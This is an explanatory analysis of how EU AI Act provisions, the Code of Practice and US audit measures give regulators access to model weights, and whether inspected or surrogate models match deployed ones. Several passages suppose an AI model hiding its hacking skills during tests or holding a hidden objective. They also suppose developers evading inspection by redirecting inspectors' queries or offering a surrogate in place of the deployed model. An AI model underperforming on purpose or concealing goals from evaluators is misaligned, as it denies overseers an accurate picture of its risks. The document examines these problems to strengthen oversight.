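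Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface for sending queries to a model, so this wording leaves open how far inside the model inspectors can look. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is more specific. Access may include:

- the model's weights and source code
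- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer's employees have.

The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the phrase probably covers activations. If so, inspectors could replace a model's activations with those from another input, or use bridges to compare a dense model with a sparse one.

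The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the inspectors' work. This would make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and tune later versions to them, but it wouldn't stop the developer from recognising the inspectors' account and sending their requests to a different model. The inspectors would also need to keep their own records, since they would lose logs that might have shown which version answered.

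To get access to a model, the Commission must adopt a decision naming the components, technical means and deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A developer could reasonably object to handing over weights if the Commission only wanted to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. The objection would be weaker if the Commission suspected the model had a hidden objective, because queries alone can't rule that out.

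The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can protect confidential information. Developers may object to an expert's appointment.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission may also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

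### Interpretable versions and matching versions

The regulation lists only things the developer already has. If the developer's researchers use a decoder for hidden reasoning or a set of transcoders, the Commission could probably demand them as part of employee-level access. The regulation does not expressly require a developer without such tools to build them.

Developers must ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This wording more naturally covers restrictions on access, such as a slow connection or a cap on queries, than the model's own complexity. The Commission might still argue that it can demand a more inspectable version, because a model that nobody can read certainly impedes some evaluations. It would have a stronger case for obtaining the weights and having its experts train a surrogate.

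Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned" but doesn't require proof that the inspected copy is the one in production. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let inspectors check this themselves, for instance by comparing hashes of the weights on the production servers with hashes of the inspected copy's weights. The regulation also lets the Commission decide how and for how long a developer shares information in real time, which could support repeated checks.

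An older version may be harder to inspect. The Commission can fine a developer for conduct up to five years earlier, or longer if an investigation restarts the limitation period. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but they must protect the weights only until they publish or securely delete them. An investigator could therefore find complete documentation for a model whose weights have been deleted.

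### Authorities that supervise high-risk systems

If the hypothetical lender operated in the EU, its credit-scoring system would generally count as high-risk, and a national financial supervisor would normally oversee it. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, these authorities get full access, where relevant to their work, to the documentation and the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test the system. They can get source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

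Article 74 doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether an authority could demand them as source code. The implementing regulation for general-purpose models lists source code and weights separately, which suggests they are different things. But the Commission derived its right to weights from an article that doesn't mention them either, only source code and other technical means. An authority could make the same argument under Article 74, though that article's conditions are stricter.

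The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. A supervisor could therefore object to the deployed system if the lender's staff couldn't interpret its scores. The requirement applies to the deployed system itself, so the lender couldn't meet it by giving the supervisor a clearer substitute.

The authorities can also examine the system in use. Under Article 21, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the provider must give them the automatic logs under its control on a reasoned request. EU product-safety law lets them carry out unannounced inspections, acquire samples under a false identity, and reverse-engineer those samples. Article 74 lets them use these powers remotely. For software, this might mean submitting test applications through ordinary customer accounts, though the product-safety law was written mainly for physical products.

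According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments also extend the AI Office's authority over AI systems, including those embedded in very large online platforms, and give it new investigatory powers. The AI Office doesn't have exclusive authority over financial institutions' systems, so the lender would still answer to its financial supervisor.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

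Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following its code of practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways.

The Code provides access for independent evaluators as well as information for the regulator. Developers must use outside evaluators before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: when the model is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed, and when the developer can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

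The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The least demanding of the three ways to meet this standard is "best practice", which means the methods that developers of the models it covers accept as the best available, so these companies have considerable influence over the standard. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If short tests are the norm, a developer could call them best practice, but the evaluator could reply that a week was not suitable for the purpose.

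After a model is released, the Code requires its developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code doesn't specify how closely the two versions must correspond.

The Code doesn't require an interpretable version, but it lists lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk. It also suggests readable reasoning that represents the model's inner workings as one way to make evaluations more reliable. If a new model's reasoning is harder to read, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, the developer may need to tell the AI Office.

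The developer must also send the AI Office a report describing its model versions, the differences in their safeguards, and the system prompt. If a deliberate change, such as more training or a new tool, materially undermines the developer's case that the model is safe, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. The AI Office can use the report to spot an undisclosed difference, but the report is the developer's own account.

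### When one model can rely on another's assessment

The "similarly safe or safer" rule is the Code's main legal test of whether models are alike. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that the rule lets a company concentrate on its largest new model. If Anthropic showed that Opus was safe and applied similar safeguards to its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, it would have much less to do for those two.

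A developer must first have a safe reference model. This can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has completed the Code's full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

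For each risk, the new model must then meet the conditions on risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences. The final wording lets the developer disregard a minor gain on a benchmark if it doesn't materially increase the risk. But any other reasonable ground for believing that the risk is materially higher disqualifies the model.

The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in the report. The comparison is between single versions. Two versions that share weights still count as different if their tools or safeguards differ. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer must deal with the models that relied on it by a deadline.

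This test is much looser than functional equivalence. Suppose the reference model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the new one solves 58. The new model passes on that benchmark, but the two may have solved as few as 18 tasks in common, in which case their results would differ on the other 82. The other conditions might catch a dangerous difference, but only if the developer knows about it or could reasonably foresee it.

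The test is also asymmetric. A surrogate might qualify as similarly safe to the deployed model because it is usually less capable, but the developer would need the deployed model to qualify as similarly safe to the surrogate. The deployed model fails the benchmark condition if it scores materially higher on a dangerous capability.

If a model qualifies, its developer also doesn't have to give the evaluators access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly reports that the Code requires for its most capable models. A poor comparison could therefore reduce scrutiny for as long as the model is in use.

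| EU provision | Access | More interpretable version | Match with the deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and answers | Records of an existing one | The Commission can ask how versions differ |
| Article 92 and its implementing regulation | Up to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Probably any that employees already use | No express proof required, but inspectors can check |
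| Article 74 | Documents and data sets, with source code under strict conditions | No separate version required | Authorities can use logs and test the product in service |
| Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Encouraged in evaluations, but not required | Evaluators get the most capable public version and a corresponding one with fewer safeguards |

### Audits in the United States

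The American measures of 2026 rely more on outside auditors than on regulators' inspections. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. Even a thorough audit in January could miss a different version of the model released in February, unless the auditor also had to return after major changes, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have created a state system for enrolling AI auditors and reporting their misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Both proposals mainly concerned who checks developers. Enrollment alone wouldn't entitle an auditor to see a model's weights, or require the developer to produce a readable version of the model.

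On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so an auditor given only a surrogate couldn't use it to compel access to the deployed model, though the auditor could refuse to approve the company's claims.

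### A surrogate in place of the weights

Suppose the Commission suspects that a chatbot's model is hiding its hacking skills during tests. The developer says its weights are too valuable to share and offers a sparse surrogate that matches the model's results on 99% of test prompts. None of the EU provisions mentions surrogates, so what follows is an interpretation of their wording, not settled law.

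The Commission could accept the surrogate as a source of leads. Article 92 allows it to discuss a developer's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access, and the surrogate might help it find prompts to try on the deployed model. If those prompts revealed the skill, the Commission might not need the weights.

If they didn't, the Commission could refuse to treat the surrogate as a substitute. The surrogate is a different model, so it probably isn't "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the Commission adopted a decision requiring access to the weights, a developer that supplied the surrogate instead would not be complying. The developer's best argument would be that the demand went further than the investigation required. The developer could propose that inspectors study the weights on its own servers, without taking a copy. The Commission could accept this if the inspectors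 could run all the tests they needed.

The Commission could also ask for more evidence about the surrogate:

- the training method, the data and every other surrogate the developer trained
- the prompts on which the two models disagreed
- a commitment to the deployed weights before the Commission chooses new prompts
- access to the deployed model's activations, to test whether both models work the same way.

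The Commission has a strong case for requesting existing records under Article 91. If it asked about every surrogate and the developer disclosed only the best of 20, the answer would be incomplete and could lead to a fine. The case for requiring a cryptographic commitment is less certain. The implementing regulation lets the Commission set the conditions of access, which could include fixing the model before testing, but it doesn't mention such commitments. An order to build a better surrogate would be the most open to challenge.

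An outside evaluator working under the Code would have less power. It could refuse to draw conclusions about the deployed model from the surrogate and say so in its report, but it couldn't order the developer to provide the weights. The developer must describe the evaluator's access in its own report to the AI Office. If the AI Office decided that the access wasn't appropriate, it could conclude that the developer wasn't following the Code and use its powers under the Act.

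Once the high-risk duties apply, the lender's supervisor would have to proceed differently. If the lender offered a decision tree in place of its network, the supervisor could ask for the logs and, if they contained enough information, run past applications through the tree. Suppose the tree's decisions differed from the network's recorded ones in 90 of 3,000 cases, and the documentation didn't show why. The supervisor could then argue that the lender's data and documentation had proved insufficient, which is one condition for demanding the source code. It would also have to show that it needed the code to assess whether the system met the Act's requirements, and a court might have to decide whether "source code" includes the weights.
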